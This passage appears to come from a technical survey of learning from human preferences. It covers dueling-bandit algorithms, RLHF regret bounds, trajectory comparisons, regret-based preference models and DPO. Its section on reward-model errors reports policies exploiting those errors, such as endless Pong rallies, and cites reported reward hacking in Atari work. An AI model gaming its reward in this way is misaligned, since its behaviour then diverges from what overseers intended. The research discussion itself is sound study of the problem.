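*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) replaces most of RUCB's optimism with random sampling. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each entry of the preference matrix, based on the wins so far. In each round, it samples a value for each pair and picks the option that beats the most others in the sampled matrix. It then samples new values for how each option would do against that one, and picks the option with the highest value as the opponent. The first option's value against itself is set at 0.5, so the algorithm compares it with itself if no other option has a higher value.

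With the table of wins above, a draw puts B ahead of A only about 2% of the time. Both of Double Thompson Sampling's sets of draws therefore favour A in about 95% of rounds, and it compares A with itself. RUCB would first compare A with B about 200 more times. Double Thompson Sampling settles on A sooner, but still compares A with B again when a draw occasionally favours B.

Random draws alone can favor the wrong option. Suppose option 1 beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while option 2 always beats every option except option 1. Option 2 has the most victories in most sampled matrices, so the learner may keep choosing it for a long time. Wu and Liu therefore keep RUCB's upper bounds as a filter, which removes option 2 once it has been compared with option 1 often enough. They report that the filter rarely takes effect in practice.

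In simulations with five search rankers, averaged over 500 runs, the method had clearly lower regret than RUCB and beat the simplest version of RMED. Its regret eventually grew about as slowly as RMED's, but reached that rate earlier.

Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm keeps a balance of wins minus losses for each option and always compares the two options with the highest balances, breaking ties in favour of those just compared. It needs no confidence bounds or random draws from a distribution. Suppose A wins the first comparison against B. A's balance is now 1, B's is −1 and all the others are at 0. A is then compared repeatedly with a new option, C, until one of them reaches 2 and the other −1. The winner then faces another new option. When all $K$ options have had a turn, the last winner has a balance of $K - 1$, all the others have −1, and a new cycle begins.

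The leader's head start grows with every cycle, so a challenger needs a longer run of good results each cycle to replace it. If the better option in each pair wins with probability at least $p$, the chance that the wrong option leads after $\ell$ cycles is at most $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^\ell$. For $p = 0.6$ and ten cycles, this bound is less than 2%.

As a result, the expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner plays. The $\ln T$ lower bound doesn't apply, because comparing the best option with its rivals adds no weak regret. But the limit depends heavily on $p$, the smallest probability that the better option wins in any pair, including pairs of bad options. Chen and Frazier count one unit of regret for each round that leaves out the best option. For ten options, their bound is about 400 rounds if $p$ is 0.8, 7,750 if it is 0.6 and 6.4 million if it is 0.51.

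These are worst cases. In a simulation with 50 options and $p = 0.8$, Winner Stays found the best option after about 500 comparisons, while RUCB's regret was still growing almost linearly.

A second version limits average regret. After each cycle, it compares the current leader with itself for a period that grows by a fixed factor each time. The factor has to be smaller than $p/(1-p)$, or the periods grow faster than the chance of a wrong leader shrinks. Chen and Frazier used a factor of 1.1, which requires $p$ above 0.524. Some pairs in the six-ranker matrix have a preference probability of 0.51, so the guarantee would cover that search engine only with a smaller factor.

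| Method | A round counts as a loss if | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| RUCB, 2013 version | either option is not the best | $K^2 \log T$ |
| RUCB, later version | either option is not the best | $K \log T$ |
| RMED | either option is not the best | $K \log T$, with the best possible constant |
| Double Thompson Sampling | either option is not the best | $K \log T + K^2 \log \log T$ |
| Winner Stays, second version | either option is not the best | $K^2 + K \log T$ |
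| Winner Stays, first version | neither option is the best | $K^2$, or $K \log K$ with a full order |

### Many options and a flat curve

None of these methods can handle a chatbot's possible answers, because there are far too many to try each one. The learner has to generalise from one option to another. In the simplest approach, $d$ features describe each option, and the hidden score is a weighted sum of them. A diner's choice between two restaurants then helps the learner estimate the weights on price, distance and cuisine, and therefore the score of every other restaurant. Regret is now the best available score minus the average score of the two options compared.

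The bounds for these methods usually grow with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$, but they hold for any gaps between the options. The $\log T$ bounds contain factors that grow without limit as the gap between the best option and its closest rival shrinks, so the difference in growth rates doesn't mean that features make learning harder.

Most of these methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which lopsided comparisons provide little information about the size of a gap, as the previous section explained. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, and the constant $\kappa$ measures how flat it gets at its worst:

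$$\kappa = \max_{i,j} \frac{1}{\sigma'(s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma'(g) = \sigma(g)\,(1 - \sigma(g))$$

| Range of scores | Largest gap | Chance that the worse option wins | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 12% | 9.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 57 |
| −5 to 5 | 10 | 0.0045% | 22,028 |

If all options are equally good, $\kappa$ is 4, its smallest possible value.

As *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* recounts, several methods from 2021 to 2024 have regret bounds of order $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$ for weighted sums of features. One method collects all the options that could still be the best and picks the most informative pair among them. Another takes the option with the highest estimated score and looks for a strong challenger. With scores between −5 and 5, their bounds are thousands of times larger than they would be without $\kappa$. This is too pessimistic, because a learner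 that is doing well mostly compares good options with each other. Their scores are close, so the labels come from the steepest part of the curve, where $1/\sigma'$ is 4 rather than 22,028.

### GINOP: choosing both options at once

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* turns this observation into an algorithm called GINOP and a tighter bound. In each round, the learner fits scores $\hat s$ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. It also keeps every scoring function that fits the labels almost as well. For each pair of options, $\omega_{ij}$ is the largest disagreement among these functions about the gap between $i$ and $j$. The learner then chooses the pair with the highest value of

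$$\hat s_i + \hat s_j + \omega_{ij}$$

Suppose the estimated scores of A, B and C are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The pairs that matter most might look like this:

| Pair | Sum of estimated scores | Disagreement about the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| A and B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| B and C | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The learner compares A with B. C's score is less certain, but its estimate is too low for the uncertainty to matter. Once the disagreement about A and B falls below 0.2, the learner compares A with itself.

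This rule guarantees that the regret in a round is never larger than $\omega_{ij}$ for the chosen pair, provided the true scores are among the functions the learner has kept. To see why, let $b$ be the best option. The learner could have chosen $b$ and $j$ instead of $i$ and $j$, or $b$ and $i$, and neither had a higher total. Therefore

$$\hat s_b - \hat s_i \leq \omega_{ij} - \omega_{bj}, \qquad \hat s_b - \hat s_j \leq \omega_{ij} - \omega_{bi}$$

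The true gap between $b$ and $i$ exceeds the estimated gap by at most $\omega_{bi}$, and the one between $b$ and $j$ by at most $\omega_{bj}$. When we add the two true gaps, $\omega_{bi}$ and $\omega_{bj}$ cancel, so the sum is at most $2\omega_{ij}$. Average regret is half this sum, so it is at most $\omega_{ij}$. The learner can therefore have high regret in a round only if plausible scoring functions still differ widely on that pair, and the new label then helps to reduce the difference.

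How long this can go on depends on the set of scoring functions that the learner considers possible. The paper measures it with a version of the eluder dimension, $D$, which is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each new pair could still surprise a learner whose scores fit all the earlier ones. If $N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different functions, the regret bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

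$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{D \ln N}{\sigma'(0)}\, T} \; + \; \kappa\, D^2 \ln N$$

The first term contains $\sigma'(0) = 1/4$, the slope of the curve at the point where the best option is compared with itself. The constant $\kappa$ appears only in the second term, which hardly grows with $T$. When rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, the bound becomes $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. Its first term matches a lower bound that the paper credits to Li and colleagues (2024), and has the same order as a known bound for learners that observe rewards directly. The paper concludes from this that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

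The conclusion is about how fast regret grows in the long run, so it allows for a constant factor such as the 57% more labels mentioned in the previous section. It also applies only after many rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is larger than the first until about round 8 million with ten features and scores between −2 and 2. With scores between −5 and 5, it stays larger for more than a trillion rounds.

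The experiments were much shorter, with 2,000 rounds and 30 options, and results were averaged over 20 runs. GINOP had lower regret than three earlier methods for weighted sums of features and two methods based on neural networks. In a third test, with a bumpy reward function of one variable, it beat two of its three competitors and did about as well as MR-LPF, a 2025 method that had already removed $\kappa$ from the main term for functions of that kind. These results support the selection rule but don't test the bound, because in the experiment with ten features the term with $\kappa$ alone is about 57,000, while the worst possible regret after 2,000 rounds is 8,000.

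The efficiency claim also assumes that every option has a hidden score, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the scores lie within known limits, and that the true scoring function is among those the learner considers. Without these conditions, the learner may never find out how large the gaps between scores are, as the impossibility results in a later section show. Nobody yet has an efficient way to compute $\omega_{ij}$ for general scoring functions, including large neural networks, which also limits the method in practice.

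### When greedy choices are enough

All the methods so far explore deliberately, whereas a greedy learner acts on its current best estimates. This is risky in an ordinary dueling bandit, because the best option may lose its first few comparisons by bad luck and never be chosen again. But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that greedy choices can be enough in preference-based training of language models, where the learner has a different objective.

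Such training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The aim is a high reward minus a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from the reference policy's. The ideal policy then has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x, y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. In each round, the learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and receives a label for the pair. It refits the reward to all the labels so far and puts the estimate straight into the formula, without any bonus for uncertainty.

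Wu and colleagues prove that regret then grows only like $\log T$. One reason is that the penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each answer's probability stays within a factor of $e^\eta$ of its value under the reference policy. The learner will therefore still sample an answer whose reward it has badly underestimated, and that answer's wins can correct the estimate. The other reason is that, with the penalty, the loss from an error in the estimated reward is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks roughly like $1/t$, so the losses add up to about $\log T$. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the losses can add up to about $\sqrt{T}$.

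The $\log T$ regret here and GINOP's $\sqrt{T}$ regret are defined differently. Wu and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the policy with the highest reward. They also count regret only for the trained policy's answers, whereas the usual dueling bandit counts it for both answers. The reference policy's answers provide much of the exploration but add nothing to this regret. If they were counted, the regret would grow in proportion to $T$, because the reference policy never improves.

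The proof assumes that the true reward function is one of a finite set of candidates, though standard arguments can extend it to infinite sets. The proof covers both the Bradley-Terry model and preferences without hidden scores, for which the target is the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Wu and colleagues show that, with a fixed dataset that covers the reference policy's answers well, greedy estimates need a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Earlier results for preferences without hidden scores required a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

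The regret bound also contains the factor $e^\eta$. The simulations used six possible answers to each prompt and $\eta = 1$, which makes the factor only 2.7. Greedy learning did about as well in these simulations as methods with an exploration bonus, with slightly higher regret. At $\eta = 10$ the factor is 22,026, almost exactly the value of $\kappa$ for scores between −5 and 5.

A strong penalty also limits what training can achieve. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer to some prompt once in a million attempts. With $\eta = 1$, even the ideal policy gives that answer at most 2.7 times in a million, so the learner loses almost nothing by failing to discover it. A developer who wants training to find such answers needs a much weaker penalty, but then the guarantee for greedy learning barely limits how many comparisons may be needed.

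## Comparing whole sequences of actions

So far, each label has covered one choice, such as a single ranking or answer. A robot that carries a cup across a room makes hundreds of small choices before anyone can tell whether it did well. Comparing two such attempts gives only one label, so the learner has to work out which actions mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### One label for many actions

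A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a stretch cut from it. The usual approach assumes that each action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ has a hidden reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and that people compare segments by their total reward. The totals then take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\left(\sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t r(s_t^2, a_t^2)\right)$$

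Suppose a robot has to grip a cup, carry it and put it down. In the first attempt it grips firmly and carries slowly. In the second it grips loosely and carries quickly. It puts the cup down gently both times. People prefer the first attempt 88% of the time, so its total reward must be 2 points higher. Many sets of step rewards produce this difference. In the three below, a loose grip and fast carrying each have a reward of 0.

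| Explanation | Reward for a firm grip | Reward for slow carrying | First attempt beats second | First attempt beats one with a firm grip and fast carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grip matters | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Only the speed matters | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Both matter equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |

Comparisons with a third attempt that combines a firm grip with fast carrying can separate these explanations, but more comparisons of the same two attempts can't. If the robot never produces that combination, the learner may attribute the preference to slow carrying and make the robot needlessly slow. The labels also contain no information about the last step, because both attempts ended gently.

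Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 points to every possible first action and subtracting 5 from every possible last action leaves all totals unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. But adding a constant to every step can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) discusses a task that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. A four-step route earns −4 and a ten-step route earns −10. After adding 2 points to every step, the routes earn 4 and 10, and the best policy is to never reach the goal. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones, because both segments' totals rise by the same amount. Developers often avoid this problem by making all attempts the same length.

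### The training loop

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 set the pattern for much later work. It runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of short segments from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or skips the pair.
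3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model makes learning from human comparisons practical. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, but people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. The model supplied a reward for every step.

The system trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels and averaged their predictions. It mainly requested labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. It also included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so it never predicted a preference with more than 95% confidence. This limits the effect of a careless label on an easy pair.

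| | Simulated robots | Atari video games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Length of a clip | 1.5 seconds, 15 to 60 steps | 1.7 seconds, 25 steps |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Result compared with training on the true reward | Nearly as good | Mixed, from much worse to better |

Each task took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little. In the game Qbert, the policy failed to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a policy trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm. The game gives points only for overtaking, which a policy rarely manages by chance early in training, but the labelers also favoured clips in which the car came closer to overtaking.

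Clip length affects how hard credit assignment is. In the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips provided more information per label but less per frame, since each label covered more actions. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which viewing time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

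To test whether comparisons limited performance, they also fitted the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip. In the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the totals varied widely in size and were hard to predict. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. More detailed labels therefore don't always produce a better policy when a neural network has to learn from them.

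Methods from 2026 need fewer labels, choose them better or replace the people who give them. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train a network on unlabelled trajectories to predict which situations follow from which actions, so the comparisons only have to identify the task. The method does not use a separate reward model, an approach that the next section covers. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, where a program generated the labels from the true reward, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. On three datasets with human labels, the method clearly outperformed competing methods on one, performed about as well on another and did slightly worse on the third.

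*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets a simulated robot arm plan its actions in a learned model of its environment. The planner adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, so the robot tries unfamiliar behaviour that might be good. The system then asks for comparisons of segments whose predicted rewards are high and uncertain. Over ten tasks, the success rate averaged over all of training was 76.1%, compared with 61–63% for three other methods. Removing the rule for choosing comparisons lowered it to 69.3%, while removing only the planner's bonus for uncertain rewards lowered it to 75.5%. The labels for these comparisons also came from the true reward, so the experiment shows faster learning from perfect answers.

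*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. The model ranks three to five still images of a robot's workspace by progress on the task, and a Plackett-Luce model turns the rankings into rewards. The best setup reached an average final success rate of 86%. Judging single images avoids dividing one label among many actions, but a still image doesn't show whether the robot moved the object gently or threw it.

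### When the policy finds errors in the reward model

A reward model can be accurate on the clips people compared and still reward the policy for the wrong behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, and the prediction may be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will be overestimated by about 3.2 points on average, and this overestimate grows as the search covers more behaviours.

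Christiano and colleagues saw the effect when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The first clips came from a policy that acted at random, which presumably lost many points and won few. The reward model could therefore learn that missing the ball is bad without learning much about winning. In this experiment, a program labeled the clips using the true score, so human mistakes can't explain the failure.

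New comparisons help because they cover the policy's current behaviour. If the policy starts to play endless rallies, clips of them appear in the next comparisons and lose to clips in which it scores. The reward model then lowers its estimate of the reward for rallies, and the policy has to change. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the error, and further training makes the policy rely on it more. In the Atari experiments, the system kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that old behaviour would not dominate the reward model's fit.

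In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. Their system beat pure imitation in seven games and surpassed human performance in two, but they also reported reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted. Yang and colleagues found that rewards fitted to comparisons in two simulated walking tasks clustered near the middle of the scale and matched the true rewards poorly. Their system earned substantially less reward when it used the fitted rewards than when it used the true ones.

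### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Nabail and colleagues' robot can be optimistic about uncertain behaviour because it will try the behaviour and receive new labels. A learner with a fixed dataset can't check its guesses, so it should prefer options that look good even under an unfavourable interpretation of the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) brought this principle, called pessimism, from ordinary reinforcement learning to learning from comparisons.

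A small example with single answers shows why it helps. Answer A was compared with answer B 10,000 times and won 75% of the comparisons. Answer C was compared with B only once and won, although its true chance of winning was 10%. Maximum likelihood then gives C the highest score the model allows, and the policy chooses C even though A is 3.3 points better. This happens in one dataset out of ten, so the average loss is 0.33 points. Collecting another million comparisons of A and B would not reduce this loss.

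A pessimistic learner judges each answer by its lowest plausible score. C's single win over B is still compatible, at the usual 5% level, with C beating B only 5% of the time, which would put C almost 3 points below B. The comparisons of A and B put A at least 1.05 points above B, so the learner chooses A.

Zhu and colleagues' method keeps the set $\Theta$ of all reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It rates each policy by its lowest average reward within that set and picks the policy with the highest rating:

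$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[ r(s, \pi(s)) - r_0 \right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward that $r$ gives to a fixed reference point, like B in the example. Without it, the minimum could be arbitrarily low because comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues recommend a reference point that appears often in the data.

There is a problem with four actions in which the plain maximum likelihood policy falls at least 0.1 points short of the best policy on average, however many comparisons it has. This can happen only if the data keep covering some action poorly. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the general bound on this shortfall is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor that measures how well the data cover the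 best policy's behaviour. The same kind of bound holds for trajectories, with the features added up over all steps.

The data have to cover a good policy, but not every bad one. A pessimistic learner can't discover good behaviour that is missing from the data. In that case, the guarantee compares the learner with the best policy that the data cover.

Computing the worst plausible reward is hard for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers of language models already use a rough substitute, the KL penalty. The reward model is usually more reliable near the reference policy, because the compared answers tend to come from policies similar to it. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy instead of uncertainty about the reward, so it also discourages unusual answers that the comparisons have shown to be good.

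### How many labelled trajectories a learner needs

Once the learner has a reward function, it can find a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Whether that policy is the right one depends on three assumptions: the labels follow from the total reward through a known link function, the true reward is among the candidates, and the data cover good behaviour. If preferences between trajectories form cycles, no reward function can explain them, and the learner has to compare policies against each other instead, as a later section discusses.

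Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, make this reduction precise for fixed datasets in which every trajectory has $H$ steps. They begin with a learner that receives one noisy number per trajectory, whose mean is that trajectory's total reward. Their algorithm fits step rewards to these numbers, estimates the value of a policy pessimistically, improves the policy and repeats. To learn from comparisons, they fit the rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of squared error and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The free constant doesn't affect which policy is best here, because all trajectories have the same length.

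With one number per trajectory, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's average total reward after about

$$n \approx \frac{C\,H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. The step rewards lie between 0 and 1. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the policy that collected the data does. If the best policy takes an important action half the time and the data contain it 5% of the time, $C$ is at least 10.

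A rough calculation explains the fourth power. The total can be as large as $H$, so the noise in one label can also be of order $H$. After $n$ trajectories, the estimated effect of each action is off by about $H/\sqrt{n}$. Errors at all $H$ steps can add up to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth when it receives only one number per trajectory. Their hardest case has a single situation at each step, two actions and no randomness in what happens next, so the learner has little to learn except which actions are good. The known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the learner receives a reward after every step, so combining the rewards into one label adds a factor of $H$. If the allowed shortfall is a fixed fraction of the maximum total, a task ten times as long needs 100 times as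 many trajectories, instead of 10,000 times as many.

For comparisons, Ren and Xie prove an upper bound that scales with $H$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way, but no matching lower bound. The bound also contains constants that depend on the link function and on the range of possible totals. Like $\kappa$ in the previous section, these constants could be large because the totals of long trajectories can differ by many points. The result therefore shows that comparisons can be enough to learn a good policy, but not that a comparison is as informative as a score.

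All of this assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. In some tasks every step has to succeed, just as one false line invalidates a proof. Ren and Xie show that with such a pass-or-fail label, the number of trajectories needed can grow like $2^H$, even with good coverage and no randomness. With 20 steps, their bound requires more than 262,000 trajectories to bring the average shortfall below one eighth. The task resembles opening a combination lock with 20 switches, where almost every attempt fails and a failure doesn't reveal which switches are wrong.

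Comparing two attempts only by whether they passed can't help, because the comparison follows from their results. A judge who can see which of two failed attempts got further adds information that those results don't contain. This judgment is similar to the comparisons of moments within an attempt that helped Nie and colleagues' robots.

### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

Knox and colleagues dispute the assumption that people compare segments by total reward. In one of their examples, a car drives fast towards a brick wall and the segment ends just before the crash. In another segment, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward because the damage hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

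They propose that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average total reward that the agent can still earn from situation $s$, and let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the same quantity if it first takes action $a$. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

and the preference probability is $P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma(\text{regret}(\tau^2) - \text{regret}(\tau^1))$. This is regret within one segment, unlike the regret of a dueling bandit.

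In the task where an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, one clip shows the agent moving from six steps away to four, and another shows it moving from four steps away to six. Both clips earn −2, so a judge who adds up rewards would be indifferent. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

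The two models also predict different preferences when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. Error-free judges who add up rewards prefer a won gamble to the safe action and the safe action to a lost gamble. As in the doctor's problem in the first section, they would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then lose on average. Judges who follow the regret model prefer the gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe action if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

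Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, even if the judges make no errors, whereas comparisons based on total reward don't always do so. But this advantage depends on the assumption that judges can already recognise good decisions, which is plausible for parking a car but much less so for a chess position or a medical treatment that the judge doesn't understand.

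To find out which model better fits people's preferences, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the result by a dollar or two per step. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 50 people's comparisons of short segments, 1,812 in total. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the vehicle in a better position relative to its start.

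The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since these losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57% and 54%. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to a nearly optimal policy, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than acting at random.

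This evidence comes from one small game, and instructions may change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their labelers to consider only what happens in the clip and ignore how the agent got into its situation, which pushes them towards adding up rewards. Even so, the Enduro labelers gave credit for getting closer to a car the agent had not yet passed, as the regret model predicts.

A mismatch between the judges and the model can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards. With a perfect fit, the learned "reward" of an action could then be $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for all others. Maximising this quantity still gives optimal behaviour. But comparisons between equally long segments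 can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step. The learned reward could therefore be 1 point higher at each step, which would again give the agent a reason to avoid the goal.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models give the same preference probabilities if both segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and if chance plays no part in how actions change the situation. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, because each word a language model writes simply extends the text.

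## Training a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers

Developers of language models can train a policy without a separate reward model, because the policy already assigns a probability to every answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived a loss that fits these probabilities directly to the comparisons. The method, DPO, still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and aims for the same policy as training with a reward model.

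### From rewards to policies and back

That policy is the one with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty, so $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\eta$ in the earlier formula for greedy learning. To find the best policy, move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

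$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective now equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Here is an example with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$:

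| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Logarithm of their ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 53% | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29% | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 18% | −1.03 |

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives the reward for which a given policy is the best one:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. In the table, each log-ratio is 1.03 below the corresponding reward, so the gaps between answers are the same in both columns.

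The Bradley-Terry model needs only those gaps. Putting them into its usual loss, with $y^+$ as the preferred answer and $y^-$ as the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a policy whose log-ratios match the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and comparisons can't determine that constant anyway.

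### One update with numbers

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 10%, the rejected answer 20% and all other answers 70%. Training starts from the reference policy, so $h = 0$ and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 50%. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,(1 - p)\left[ \nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \right], \qquad p = \sigma(\beta h)$$

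Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy stores one adjustable number for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 2, the update raises the preferred answer's number by $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. After rescaling, the preferred answer has a probability of 16.7%, the rejected one 12.3% and the others 71.0%.

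The gap $h$ is now 1, and the predicted preference is 62%. If the next label agrees, the step shrinks to 0.38, and if it disagrees, the step is 0.62 in the opposite direction. This is the same correction used in fitting scores. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor $1 - p$, the language model could degenerate.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning on a reward model, and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue. It is also simpler to run, because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. If the answers in a dataset came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the preferred ones, so that training starts from a policy closer to the data.

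### Preferences that never vary

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that training with a reward model relies on two approximations. The first is that comparisons can be replaced with scores, and the second is that the reward model is accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids only the second.

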